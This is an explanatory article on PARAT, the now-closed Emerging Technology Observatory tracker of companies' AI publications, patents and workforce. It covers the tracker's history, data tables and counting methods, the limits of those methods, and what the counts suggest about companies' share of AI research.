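# PARAT, the Emerging Technology Observatory's tracker of companies' AI research, patents and workforce

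## What PARAT was, which companies it covered and what remains of it

The Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT) was a free website that showed how many artificial intelligence (AI) research papers each company published, how many AI patents it filed and how many people with relevant skills it employed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, built it for researchers, analysts and policymakers. From 2024 it was part of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public platform for data and tools that CSET launched in 2022. By the end of 2024 PARAT covered 691 companies, including Alphabet, Tencent, Walmart and a number of young AI developers. ETO took the site offline on 11 May 2026. The 14 October 2025 version of the underlying dataset, the Private-Sector AI Indicators, can still be downloaded, but ETO no longer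 updates it.

### Why PARAT had several measures and no overall score

Many questions in AI policy start from a list of AI companies. To measure how often foreign investors buy into American AI firms, for example, a researcher must first decide which firms count. *Identifying AI-Related Companies* (Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky, 2020) argued that the right list depends on the question. A researcher worried about technology leaking abroad would look for companies with sensitive applications, while one gauging the health of the whole sector would also include firms that apply well-known techniques to consumer products.

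Their solution was to turn each concept, step by step, into a rule that a computer can apply. Their worked example starts with domestic companies that have sensitive or strategic AI applications. They restate this as companies that have highly cited AI papers or have hired highly skilled AI scientists. The last step sets specific thresholds, such as ten or more papers that mention machine learning and have at least 20 citations, or three or more employees from top graduate programmes.

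Arnold and colleagues tried this on 164 companies, all those with at least two recent hires from leading American AI doctoral programmes, a cutoff they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The companies' ranks varied a good deal by measure. Facebook came second for doctoral hires but 21st for AI patent families (a patent family is all the applications and grants, in any country, for one invention). Amazon came fourth for hires and 30th for patents. IBM led on patents with 9,047 families but ranked 30th for papers at top AI conferences. The conference ranks are less reliable than the others, because the publication database had no data for four of the thirteen conferences on the team's list, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most important in machine learning.

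PARAT showed its counts of companies' AI research, patents and workers side by side and never combined them into one score. On the page for the first version, the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, CSET explained that there was no one correct definition of an AI company. A firm with many AI patents might matter for trade policy or intellectual property law, while a firm with a lot of research might matter for debates about higher education or federal research funding. CSET left researchers to judge how active a company was in AI, and in which areas relevant to their question. The Emerging Technology Observatory later noted in its user guide that being in or out of PARAT did not settle whether a company was an AI company.

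### From the 2021 beta to the 2026 shutdown

The first public version was a beta, which CSET last updated on 26 August 2021. It had publication and patent counts but no workforce data, though CSET already planned to add AI jobs. It covered companies that CSET considered relevant to research on AI and national security. Between February and June 2022, CSET published ten short analyses of the beta, which then included 1,311 companies.

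A second version took longer than CSET expected. In *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* (March 2022), CSET scheduled it for later that year. In *Previewing PARAT 2.0*, the last of the ten analyses, Toney (2022) told readers to look out for it without giving a date, and CSET eventually promised a 2024 relaunch on the tool's page.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) released a new version of PARAT on 26 June 2024, adding workforce figures and making the underlying dataset public. ETO suggested questions for users to explore, such as how Walmart's AI workforce compared with Google's and which companies had many AI patents but very few papers. The new version covered 690 companies, roughly half as many as the beta, according to Makaryan's *Tracking AI-Related Activities in the Private Sector* (2024). Differences between the two versions' totals don't measure growth or decline in the industry,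 because the versions cover different samples of companies.

ETO normally refreshed the data about once a month. Around the turn of 2025, it paused updates to many of its tools while it changed the sources of its publication data. It described the change in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* in October 2025. ETO last updated PARAT on 14 October 2025.

On 25 March 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) announced that it would close PARAT along with ORCA, a tracker of open-source software used in research. *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* (2026) explains that ETO's growing set of tools and datasets had forced the team to prioritize, and that it wanted to focus on its remaining tools and on new ones. The tools it would keep included AGORA (a collection of AI laws and policies), Scout (which follows Chinese-language writing on science and technology), the Map of Science, and PATHWISE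 (which covers the American technology workforce).

### How companies got in

ETO and CSET chose the companies based on their own research priorities and users' requests. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Indicators lists no other selection criteria, and ETO acknowledged in the user guide that it had found companies by various methods and for different reasons. The sample therefore does not represent the AI industry as a whole.

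PARAT's selection of companies affected its rankings. In March 2022, the five companies with the most AI patents in the PARAT beta were IBM, Microsoft, Google, the Chinese financial group Ping An and the Chinese search company Baidu. CSET ran the same ranking for the same period over its full patent data, which included every organisation that had filed. That top five was IBM, Baidu, Tencent, Samsung and the State Grid Corporation of China, the state electricity utility, so only IBM and Baidu were on both lists.

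Once a company was on the list, staff had to find it in databases where its name appeared in different forms. CSET gives the example of "Intel", "Intel Corp" and "Intel Corporation". Annotators collected each company's aliases by hand, looked up its identifiers in outside databases and wrote a search pattern to find its name in databases that had no identifier for it.

They also matched many subsidiaries to their parents, so that a subsidiary's papers and patents count toward the parent company. In other cases the source databases had already merged the two. ETO believes that the figures for most significant subsidiaries are included in the parent's, but its list of merged subsidiaries is incomplete. The 2020 study treated LinkedIn as separate from Microsoft, and DeepMind as separate from Google. Its counts are therefore not directly comparable with those in the Indicators, and the years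 between the two also make them harder to compare.

### Company groups and stage labels

ETO sorted some of the companies into three groups for comparison, and a company can belong to more than one:

- **S&P 500** contains the members of the stock index of about 500 large American listed companies, as of May 2024.
- **Global Big Tech** contains major multinational technology companies that ETO's analysts selected.
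- **GenAI Contenders** contains companies that the analysts identified as especially active in generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

The S&P 500 group is the only one whose membership someone outside ETO could reconstruct. It is also the largest, with around 70% of all the companies covered. Its membership was fixed in May 2024, so even in the final version of the data, the group excludes companies that joined the index later and includes those that have since left.

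A simple algorithm also assigned each company a stage label, using data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. A company is "Mature" if its shares trade publicly, it has more than a thousand employees, or its most recent funding came from a late-stage round (usually Series D or later). Among the rest, a company is "Growth" if its last round was mid-stage (Series A to C) and "Startup" if it was early, such as seed or angel funding. "Unknown" is for private companies with no funding information and either fewer than a thousand employees or no employee data.

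The labels can differ from ordinary usage. A three-year-old AI developer that has just raised a Series D round is "Mature" under these rules, and a small private firm that has never raised outside funding is likely to be "Unknown" however old it is.

The beta used the same rules, and CSET's *Exploring the Company Stage of Development Feature in PARAT* reports its counts by stage. Of the 1,311 companies, 698 were mature, 260 were in the growth stage, 55 were startups and 298 (23 percent) were unknown. CSET's text gives that last share as 13 percent, which is an arithmetic error. CSET thought mature companies were probably over-represented, because it found companies through their papers, patents and research spending, and older firms have more of all three. About 73 percent of the American companies were mature and 21 percent were in the growth stage, compared with 44 and 53 percent of the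 Chinese ones.

### What a user saw

The main page of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT) was a table with one row per company, sorted by default from most AI publications to fewest. In the version of 18 December 2024, Alphabet was in the top row, with 11,213 AI publications, 4,387 AI patents, 5,924 AI workers and 89,655 people in "Tech Team 1", CSET's wider category of technical staff who might plausibly work with AI. The table showed the company's rank on each measure next to the number. Alphabet was first for publications, sixth for patents, fifth for AI workers and sixth for Tech Team 1.

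Users could sort by any column, add or remove columns, and filter the table with menus and sliders, for instance to show companies in one country with more than a given number of patents. When they chose one of the groups, the table listed its members and added a summary row for the whole group. The web address changed with each filter, so a saved link led back to the same view. A download button exported the current view as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. For an October 2024 article on AI in the S&P 500, ETO's staff filtered the table, exported the results and did the rest of the work in Excel.

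Clicking a company's name opened a page with a short description, trend lines and more detailed breakdowns. Alphabet's page divided its AI patents by technique, such as computer vision or speech processing, and by use, such as transportation or the life sciences, with a growth rate for each. Company pages also gave ranks, which could differ widely from one measure to another. On the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* page, the company ranked 262nd in PARAT for AI articles, with nine between 2014 and 2024, but 50th for citations per article, with an average of 60.78.

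### What is still available

The data are on Zenodo, an open repository for research files, and ETO also lists them on its data portal, *Our datasets*. Zenodo holds more than one version. Melot, Arnold and colleagues (2024) deposited *CSET Private-Sector AI Indicators* as an 810-kilobyte file with the date 24 June 2024 in its name. Melot and colleagues published a second version of 34 megabytes on 18 July 2024, and a further record has a 35.9-megabyte file with no date in its name. Readers who want the final data need the version of 14 October 2025.

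ETO's documentation of the dataset is still online, and so is the code, in CSET's archived GitHub repository, *PARAT*. The company_linkage folder contains the programs that matched companies across databases and produced the counts, and the web folder contains those that built the site. Outsiders can read the code to see how CSET calculated its numbers, but to rerun all of it they would need the same source databases, some of which are commercial.

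The download consists of five tables. They share a numeric ID for each company, which allows a user to join them.

| Table | One row for each | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| core | company | Location, sector, stage, groups and parent company; ten-year totals for publications and patents; the latest workforce counts |
| yearly_publication_counts | company, measure and year | Trends over time in publications and patents |
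| ticker | stock exchange listing | The company's ticker symbol and the exchange where its shares trade |
| alias | alternative name | Other names of the company, with the language of each |
| id | outside identifier | Links to the same company in other databases |

Most users will need only the core table. Besides the main totals, it has separate patent counts for 19 areas of use, from agriculture to transportation, and for ten techniques and applications. One column links to PARAT's company pages, but those links no longer work.

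The yearly table is easy to miss because ETO left it out of the list of tables at the start of the documentation. Despite its name, it covers patents as well as publications. It has no workforce figures, which PARAT provides only as a single count per company. Each row shows whether ETO considered that year's data materially complete. A trend line that includes incomplete years can show a recent fall caused only by late data.

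The id table is useful mainly for combining the Indicators with other data. It gives each company's identifiers, where they exist, in Crunchbase, LinkedIn, the business database PermID and the Research Organization Registry, a public list of institutions that do research. It also includes the search patterns that ETO's annotators wrote, so users can look for the same companies in databases without these identifiers.

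## How papers, patents and employees were counted

### Finding a company's records

ETO used the identifiers in the id table to find each company in its source databases. It found companies in data on scholarly papers by their Research Organization Registry codes, and in data on employees by their LinkedIn addresses. PermID and Crunchbase supplied descriptive details such as a company's sector.

For publications, ETO relied on the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), CSET's combined database of over 280 million scholarly articles. The MAC uses software to group variants of an employer's name, such as "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research", though ETO acknowledges in the MAC's documentation that the software misses some variants. The MAC also keeps divisions and subsidiaries separate from their parent companies, so ETO had to combine them when it built the Indicators.

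Affiliations are specific to each paper, so when a professor leaves a university for a company, her earlier papers stay credited to the university. ETO could not credit a paper to any company if ETO's sources did not list the authors' employers, and about a fifth of the articles in the MAC have no author information.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

The MAC contains peer-reviewed papers, working papers and preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Software tries to merge copies of the same work so that a preprint later published in a journal counts once, under the earlier year.

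To find AI papers, CSET trained SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, on titles and abstracts from arXiv, an open repository where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. CSET then ran the model on every other MAC article from 2010 or later that had an English title or abstract. Separate models label papers on computer vision, natural language processing and robotics, and any paper with one of those labels also gets the AI label.

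*AI on AI* (2024) reports that CSET's classifier labelled arXiv papers with 96 percent accuracy. The classifier was trained on the same kind of paper, so it may do worse on others, such as a medical journal article that describes its use of AI in other terms. It also can't label a paper that has no English title or abstract, which lowers the counts of companies whose staff publish in other languages.

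AI safety papers were harder to identify because there was no collection of tagged papers to train a model on. ETO wrote its own definition, which covers robustness, misspecified goals, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. It is broad enough that a paper on explaining a credit-scoring model's decisions could count. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first marks in 75 percent of cases. The team then wrote 83 labelling rules, most of them simple matches on keywords, text patterns or dates. It used the rules to label the hand-marked papers and another 15,000, and trained the final model on the results.

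Of the papers the model labeled as AI safety research, 73.1 percent really were about AI safety (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the real AI safety papers (its recall). If those rates held for a company with 100 real AI safety papers, the Indicators would show about 109, including 80 of the real ones and 29 others. The total would be close, but more than a quarter of the papers counted would not be about AI safety. For a company with only three or four safety papers, one or two errors could change the count substantially.

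CSET used a large language model (LLM), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to identify papers on LLMs. The model summarised each paper's title and abstract in one sentence, then used the summary to classify the paper as relevant or not to developing LLMs. Papers that only use a chatbot for another purpose should therefore not count. A paper also needed the ordinary AI label. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, tested the method on a random sample they had labelled by hand. The method found all the relevant papers, but about one in eight of the papers it selected was not relevant. By the end of 2024 it had identified 58,764 LLM papers published since 2010.

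### Citations, conferences and joint papers

ETO counted an AI paper as highly cited if its citation count was at or above the 90th percentile for AI papers from the same year, so about one in ten qualifies. Comparing papers within a year makes the measure fairer to recent ones, which have had less time to collect citations. According to ETO's *Microsoft* page from 2024, 2,762 (28 percent) of the company's 9,807 AI articles from 2013 to 2023 were highly cited.

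A separate column counts papers at 13 top conferences:

- **General AI:** AAAI and IJCAI
- **Machine learning:** NeurIPS and ICML
- **Computer vision:** CVPR, ECCV and ICCV
- **Language:** ACL, NAACL and EMNLP
- **Data mining, information retrieval and the web:** SIGKDD, SIGIR and the Web Conference

The list leaves out ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and all robotics conferences. A company that does mostly robotics will therefore look weaker on this measure than on its total number of AI papers. The figures may be lower still because a quarter of the articles in the MAC have no journal, conference or repository on record.

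When several organisations write a paper together, each gets full credit. In an example from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a paper with two authors from Microsoft, one from the University of Texas and one from Pfizer counts as one paper for Microsoft and one for Pfizer. The university doesn't appear in the Indicators, which cover only companies. Dividing the credit by author would have given Microsoft half a paper and Pfizer a quarter.

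Full credit is a reasonable way to count the papers a company took part in, but it shows little about how much of the work the company did. It also favours companies that collaborate widely. Adding up companies' totals counts their joint papers more than once.

### Missing papers and the October 2025 revision

Much commercial research is never published, so publication counts don't include it. A company that stops publishing its best work will seem to be doing less research. Nobody knows how much research goes unpublished, or how the amount differs between companies.

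Published papers can be missing too. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years in the MAC may be materially incomplete, because its sources take time to add new papers. The gap in Chinese papers is more lasting, because many appear only in Chinese journals outside the MAC's sources. Earlier versions of the MAC covered these journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to them.

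In October 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory announced a revision that changed the publication counts in three ways. First, it removed Web of Science, a commercial database owned by Clarivate, as part of a move towards open data. The removal reduced the number of publications in the MAC by roughly 7 percent. The remaining sources are arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens.

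The second change was a new system for identifying authors' employers, which added more than 3 million links between papers and organisations. It also corrected errors, so some counts went down. Third, ETO updated the model that sorts papers into research fields, so some papers changed fields. A separate model applies the AI label.

ETO found that the losses from dropping Web of Science were fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on overall totals. The change is therefore unlikely to distort comparisons between countries much, but an individual company could still have lost or gained more papers than average. If a company has fewer AI papers in the final dataset than in a copy saved in 2024, the revision may be the reason.

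### Patents and patent families

A patent is valid only in the country or region whose patent office granted it. A company that wants protection in several places has to apply in each, so one invention can have many patent documents. ETO counted each patent family as one patent to avoid counting the same invention more than once.

Grouping patent documents into families greatly reduces the count. An early version of the data, which CSET built with the patent research firm 1790 Analytics, had 287,532 AI patent documents from January 2000 to March 2020 but only 155,770 families (Thomas and Murdick, *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The Indicators also draw on The Lens and on PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database.

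CSET identified AI patents by combining keywords with the classification codes that patent offices assign to each application. It used the same approach to sort patents by technique and area of use. A patent family can belong to several categories. For example, a voice-controlled system for a self-driving car could count under both speech processing and transportation. Adding up the category counts therefore doesn't give a company's total.

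Patents reflect some kinds of AI work better than others. American law treats algorithms as abstract ideas, so an applicant has to show that the invention is more than an algorithm, for instance by tying it to a practical use. A car maker that uses AI to control its brakes may find this easier than a laboratory that discovers a better way to train models. Patent counts also leave out inventions that companies keep secret.

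### Filed and granted patents

The main patent figure in PARAT counted filed patents. After a company files, an examiner decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and the company gets enforceable rights only if the patent office grants the patent. The Indicators have a separate column for granted patents, which counts families with at least one grant anywhere in the world.

Companies can rank differently by patents filed than by patents granted. In CSET's December 2024 version of PARAT, Tencent had filed 10,493 AI patent families and IBM 9,135. But IBM was granted 6,079 patents between 2013 and 2023 and Tencent 3,693, according to Georgetown figures that Semafor reported in October 2024. Baidu was second on grants, with 5,567. The filed and granted figures come from different dates and cover different periods, so dividing grants by filings would not give either company's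 success rate.

One possible reason for the reversal is that many Chinese applications are weak. Thomas and Murdick report that only 26 percent of domestic applications in China led to a grant in 2017, compared with 68 percent of foreign ones. Some observers blamed subsidies that rewarded companies for filing. But by 2019 China's overall success rate had reached 45 percent, similar to the US rate. These rates cover patents of all kinds and are not specific to Tencent.

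Timing may also explain part of the gap, since some of Tencent's filings may not have been examined yet. In China, an applicant can wait up to three years before requesting an examination, so a grant can take from under two years to more than four. In the United States, a grant took just under two years on average in 2020. Counting filed patents gives an earlier view of what a company is working on than counting granted ones, which leaves out applications that failed or are still pending.

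Most patent offices keep an application confidential for 18 months, and the data can take even longer to reach the sources ETO used. The Indicators therefore undercount patents filed by new companies and by older ones that have only recently turned to AI.

### Growth rates

For both publications and patents, ETO calculated "recent growth" as the average yearly percentage change over the last three years of complete data. This average can be zero even when output has fallen. If a company publishes 100 AI papers in one year, 150 in the next and 75 in the third, its output falls by a quarter, but the yearly changes of +50 percent and −50 percent average to zero. This happens because the 50 percent fall is measured from a larger number than the 50 percent rise. A steady decline from 100 to 75 over two years would be about 13 percent a year.

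Small counts also exaggerate percentage growth. Going from one paper to three is a 200 percent increase, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 is only a 10 percent increase.

The periods PARAT called "recent" were also several years old. In 2024, Microsoft's page showed 18.1 percent growth in AI research for 2018 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For patents, ETO estimated that the three years counted as recent were usually three to six years in the past, which would be roughly 2019 to 2022 in the final dataset of October 2025.

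### Employees

The workforce figures come from Revelio Labs, which compiles public LinkedIn profiles and uses an algorithm to assign each job to one of 1,000 standard roles. CSET then reviewed the roles by hand to decide which belonged in Tech Team 1, its category of workers with technical skills and a reasonable probability of working with AI.

ETO's documentation describes 111 clearly technical roles, such as software engineer and data centre operator, and 26 additional ones that count only if the worker has a technical degree. The 26 are probably included in the 111. CSET's *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023), which the documentation cites for the method, lists 111 roles in total, of which 26 require a degree and 85 don't.

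The degree rule applies to ambiguous job titles. A development manager, for example, might lead programmers or raise money for a charity. Workers in 23 of the roles need at least a bachelor's degree in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering to be counted. Those in the other three (professor, researcher and scientist) need a PhD in one of those subjects, mathematics or statistics.

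Tech Team 1 is a very broad category that includes network technicians, Salesforce developers and user-experience designers, many of whom may do no work on AI. For a company like a bank, the count is closer to the size of its technical staff than of its AI team.

"AI workers" are a subset of Tech Team 1, meant to include people who very likely work with AI. They must have a role directly related to data science or technical research. If the position required an undergraduate degree, they must also have one in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering. If it required a PhD, they must have one related to AI. In December 2024 Alphabet had about fifteen times as many people in Tech Team 1 as it had AI workers.

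The narrower rule still wrongly includes some workers and omits others. For example, it leaves out a data scientist whose only degree is in statistics, if the job called for a bachelor's degree. It can also miss people who don't list their education on LinkedIn. In CSET's 2023 study, only about two-thirds of the 6.4 million technical workers in the United States gave their college and degree.

Many people whose job titles and degrees suit AI work don't build AI. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) used the duties described in American job advertisements to find roles that contribute directly to developing AI systems. Only 52 percent of advertisements for data scientists were for such roles, compared with 94 percent of those for machine-learning engineers. They estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States did this work in March 2026. CSET's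 earlier method, which counted whole occupations, gave nearly 28 million.

Neither total is directly comparable with PARAT's figures, which used different data and rules, but the gap shows how much the count depends on the definition. CSET explained in April 2026 that counting by occupation measures the potential supply of AI talent and can miss AI developers whose occupation isn't on the list. Tech Team 1 includes all database administrators, while CSET's new definition of an AI development job excludes cloud database administrators.

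Both workforce columns count people whose LinkedIn profiles placed them at the company. They do not measure how many people the company hired in a given year or how many jobs it advertised, although ETO described the data as covering "hiring" and in places referred to "job postings".

The employee counts are least reliable outside the United States. LinkedIn is less popular in many other countries, and China and Russia block it. A local version operated in China from 2021 to 2023, and the Indicators include data from that period. Even so, the December 2024 version gave Alibaba only 2,103 people in Tech Team 1, implausibly few for a company with well over 100,000 employees. ETO told users to treat all workforce figures for companies outside the United States with extreme caution. The OECD is stricter with its own LinkedIn statistics. According to its methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, it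 generally includes only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of the labour force, except for India.

The workforce figures are also older than the rest of the dataset. ETO stopped updating them in late 2024 while it changed how it received the data, and it had not resumed by the final version in October 2025. The figures therefore don't reflect hiring or layoffs since late 2024, though ETO still describes them in its documentation as "roughly current".

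## What the counts show about companies' part in AI research

### The ten companies with the most AI papers

In the 18 December 2024 version of PARAT, Alphabet, Microsoft and IBM had published far more AI research than any other company. The table lists the ten companies that CSET credited with the most AI publications. The publication and patent columns cover about ten years, while the workforce columns give a single count of each company's staff. The last column shows patents divided by publications.

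| Company | AI publications | AI patents | AI workers | Tech Team 1 | Patents per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (US) | 11,213 | 4,387 | 5,924 | 89,655 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft (US) | 10,706 | 4,146 | 5,598 | 108,641 | 0.4 |
| IBM (US) | 7,978 | 9,135 | 6,536 | 120,809 | 1.1 |
| Tencent (China) | 4,915 | 10,493 | 1,010 | 6,457 | 2.1 |
| Huawei (China) | 4,892 | 4,813 | 991 | 20,186 | 1.0 |
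| Alibaba (China) | 4,316 | 2,164 | 409 | 2,103 | 0.5 |
| Amazon (US) | 4,026 | 1,988 | 15,009 | 134,139 | 0.5 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 3,534 | 7,228 | 659 | 10,407 | 2.0 |
| Intel (US) | 3,038 | 2,191 | 1,240 | 28,037 | 0.7 |
| Meta (US) | 3,032 | 1,072 | 1,902 | 13,309 | 0.4 |

Alphabet, Microsoft and IBM had 29,897 of the ten companies' 57,650 publication credits, or about 52 percent. The number of separate papers is smaller, because joint papers count more than once. The three companies would have a smaller share of the credits of all 691 companies, and a much smaller share of all AI research.

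The six American companies had 69 percent of the publication credits but 48 percent of the patents, while the three Chinese companies had 24 percent of the credits and 37 percent of the patents. Part of this difference may arise because the MAC misses many papers in Chinese and because subsidies in China may have encouraged weak patent applications. But nationality doesn't explain the whole pattern. Samsung's ratio of patents to papers was almost as high as Tencent's, and Alibaba's was about the same as Amazon's. A high ratio doesn't mean that a company is good at turning its research into inventions, because its patents may have little to do with its papers.

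Amazon had more AI workers than any other company in PARAT. It had about two and a half times as many as Alphabet, but only about a third as many papers. Many of Amazon's AI workers may build or run products and never write papers. This comparison would not work for Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba or Samsung, because LinkedIn covers their staff poorly.

### AI in retail, finance and energy

In October 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory used PARAT to see how far AI had spread through the S&P 500. It compared the companies' AI publications, patents and workers, then grouped the companies by industry. Software and technology equipment companies led, as expected. Retail and finance companies also employed many AI workers on average, and retail and car companies published a lot of AI research.

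One very large company can raise an industry's average. If ETO classed Amazon as a retailer, Amazon's 15,009 AI workers could explain much of the retail result, but Walmart also had hundreds of AI papers and patents and well over a thousand AI workers. ExxonMobil, the leader in the energy and utilities group, had dozens of AI papers and patents and nearly 500 AI workers. Even in industries such as consumer goods, companies tended to have at least a few AI papers and patents and dozens or hundreds of AI workers.

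The worker counts are the weakest part of this evidence, because many data scientists do not develop AI. Papers and patents are better evidence that a company did some of its own AI work, though a handful in ten years is very little for an S&P 500 company.

ETO also compared the leading S&P 500 companies with foreign ones, using only papers and patents. It found a small group with thousands of both. Microsoft, Alphabet, IBM, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu had the most, and the group also included Samsung, Toyota and the German companies Bosch and Siemens. Many less familiar foreign companies, often Chinese, matched or exceeded major American technology companies. ETO concluded that the American private sector had no monopoly on AI.

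That conclusion is sound, but the comparison can't show how many foreign companies are as active as the American ones, because ETO included every company in the S&P 500 and only a selection from abroad. Its chart also used logarithmic scales, on which the distance from 100 to 1,000 papers is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000, so companies that look close together near the top can be thousands of papers apart.

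### Companies' share of AI papers

PARAT's research counts show only how AI research is distributed among the companies it covers. PARAT has no figures for universities, so its counts can't be used to test many researchers' claim that companies now dominate AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), for instance, concludes that companies' financial resources have given them a dominant position in AI research and development.

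The argument became prominent with a 2020 study by Ahmed and Wahed. According to Färber and Tampakis's summary in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), the study found that companies' presence had grown at all the major AI conferences and that companies were working more with elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed attributed this to a "compute divide", in which large companies have the computing power that modern AI research needs and most universities lack it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites 2023 work by Ahmed and colleagues for the same divide, and adds that participation in elite AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to specialised hardware.

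Universities still write most AI papers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 to universities, 12.4 percent to government institutions and 11.5 percent to companies. In the United States, companies' share was about a quarter.

These figures are not good evidence of a trend. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), attributed 7.1 percent of 2023 papers to companies and 84.9 percent to universities. The universities' share is unlikely to have fallen by 17 percentage points in one year. The share of papers whose authors' country was unknown nearly doubled over the same year, to 39.3 percent, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects changes in the source data. The sector figures exclude papers with unknown affiliations, so the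 same problem could have distorted them.

The databases may also miss some of the most important papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that existing databases contain mainly journal articles, while researchers often present the most advanced AI work at conferences, so its team collected papers directly from conference websites.

The rule for counting a "company paper" makes an even larger difference. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined research on natural language processing (NLP), which deals with how computers handle human language. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one author from a company, but fewer than 3 percent had only company authors. Companies' share of the research therefore looks about ten times as large under the first rule, which is the one PARAT used.

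The high counts for Alphabet and Microsoft in PARAT are compatible with a field in which universities write most of the papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) looked at research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It attributed 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies, which gives companies about 22 percent of the total. Yet Google and Microsoft published the most papers of any institution, ahead of Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford.

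At five leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably, but it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. This finding comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which used large language models to analyse 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024. The conferences grew tenfold over the decade, from 1,206 papers to 12,026, so companies could have published more papers while their share fell.

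Funding followed a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 11 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. But companies can fund university research without any of their staff being authors. According to the study, the drop in funding does not necessarily mean companies were less involved.

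### Companies' share of citations

Companies do better on citations than on numbers of papers. Färber and Tampakis compared about a decade of AI papers from universities and companies and found that those with a company author received significantly more citations. For generative AI, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 corporate papers from 2020 to March 2025, after adjusting for authorship. These papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, far above the academic average.

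More citations do not necessarily mean better research. Färber and Tampakis also found that company papers got much more attention online, which may bring in more citations. Companies may also hire researchers who are already successful. An earlier study by Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics whose work had more impact were more likely to move to industry.

Earlier studies differ on how large the advantage is. Klinger and colleagues found that it remained after they accounted for a paper's year, its topics and the number of institutions involved. Hartmann and Henkel, who studied conference papers from 2004 to 2016, found that corporate and academic work was similar in quality on average. Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation patterns may have changed since then.

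The most-cited papers give a different picture again. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition sorted the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year by who wrote them:

| Year | Universities only | Companies only | Universities and companies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

The 2022 row adds up to 98 because two papers had authors of unknown affiliation. "Other" includes combinations such as a company working with a government laboratory.

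Stanford HAI emphasises the decline in company-only papers, which fell further, to six, in 2024. But companies also took part in many of the joint papers. Adding the two columns gives 48 papers in 2021, 54 in 2022 and 32 in 2023, so companies' share of the top papers fell from about half to about a third. In 2024, Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100, more than the number of company-only papers. These lists can still change as newer papers gain citations.

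### Companies' share of models and computing power

Companies' lead is clearest in building AI models. The 2026 AI Index uses a list of notable models compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that selects models for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies built 87 (91.6 percent), universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two.

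The companies that publish the most research are often not those that build the largest number of notable models. OpenAI had 19 models on Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025, Google had 12, Alibaba had 11 and Anthropic, which was far down PARAT's publication ranking, had seven. Microsoft and IBM, second and third in that ranking, were not among the 20 organisations on the list. A researcher who chose companies by publication count would therefore miss some of the most important AI developers.

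Companies' and universities' shares of computing power are harder to measure. Stanford HAI reports that companies trained the notable models that used the most computing power, and that large cloud companies' data centres are driving the growth in AI computing worldwide. This supports the idea of a compute divide, but the training figures cover individual notable models, many of them commercial products, so they do not show companies' share of all the computing used for AI research.

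### When companies publish less of their research

Stanford HAI said in its 2025 edition that many industrial AI labs were publishing less often or disclosing less in their papers as competition grew. If so, a company's publication count can fall while its research grows. For example, a company that finishes 100 research projects and publishes 80 of them one year, then finishes 200 and publishes 60 the next, has doubled its research while its publication count has fallen by a quarter.

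Delaying publication lowers a company's paper count temporarily. If a company that publishes ten papers a month starts holding each one back for six months, it will publish 60 papers in the first year instead of 120. After that its count will return to 120 a year, though each paper will describe older work.

Most of the evidence that leading companies are becoming more secretive is indirect. The fall in their share of conference papers fits this explanation, but it could also mean that universities' output grew faster. The evidence about models is firmer. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed basic details, such as size, of some of their largest models. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried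 about trade secrets (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

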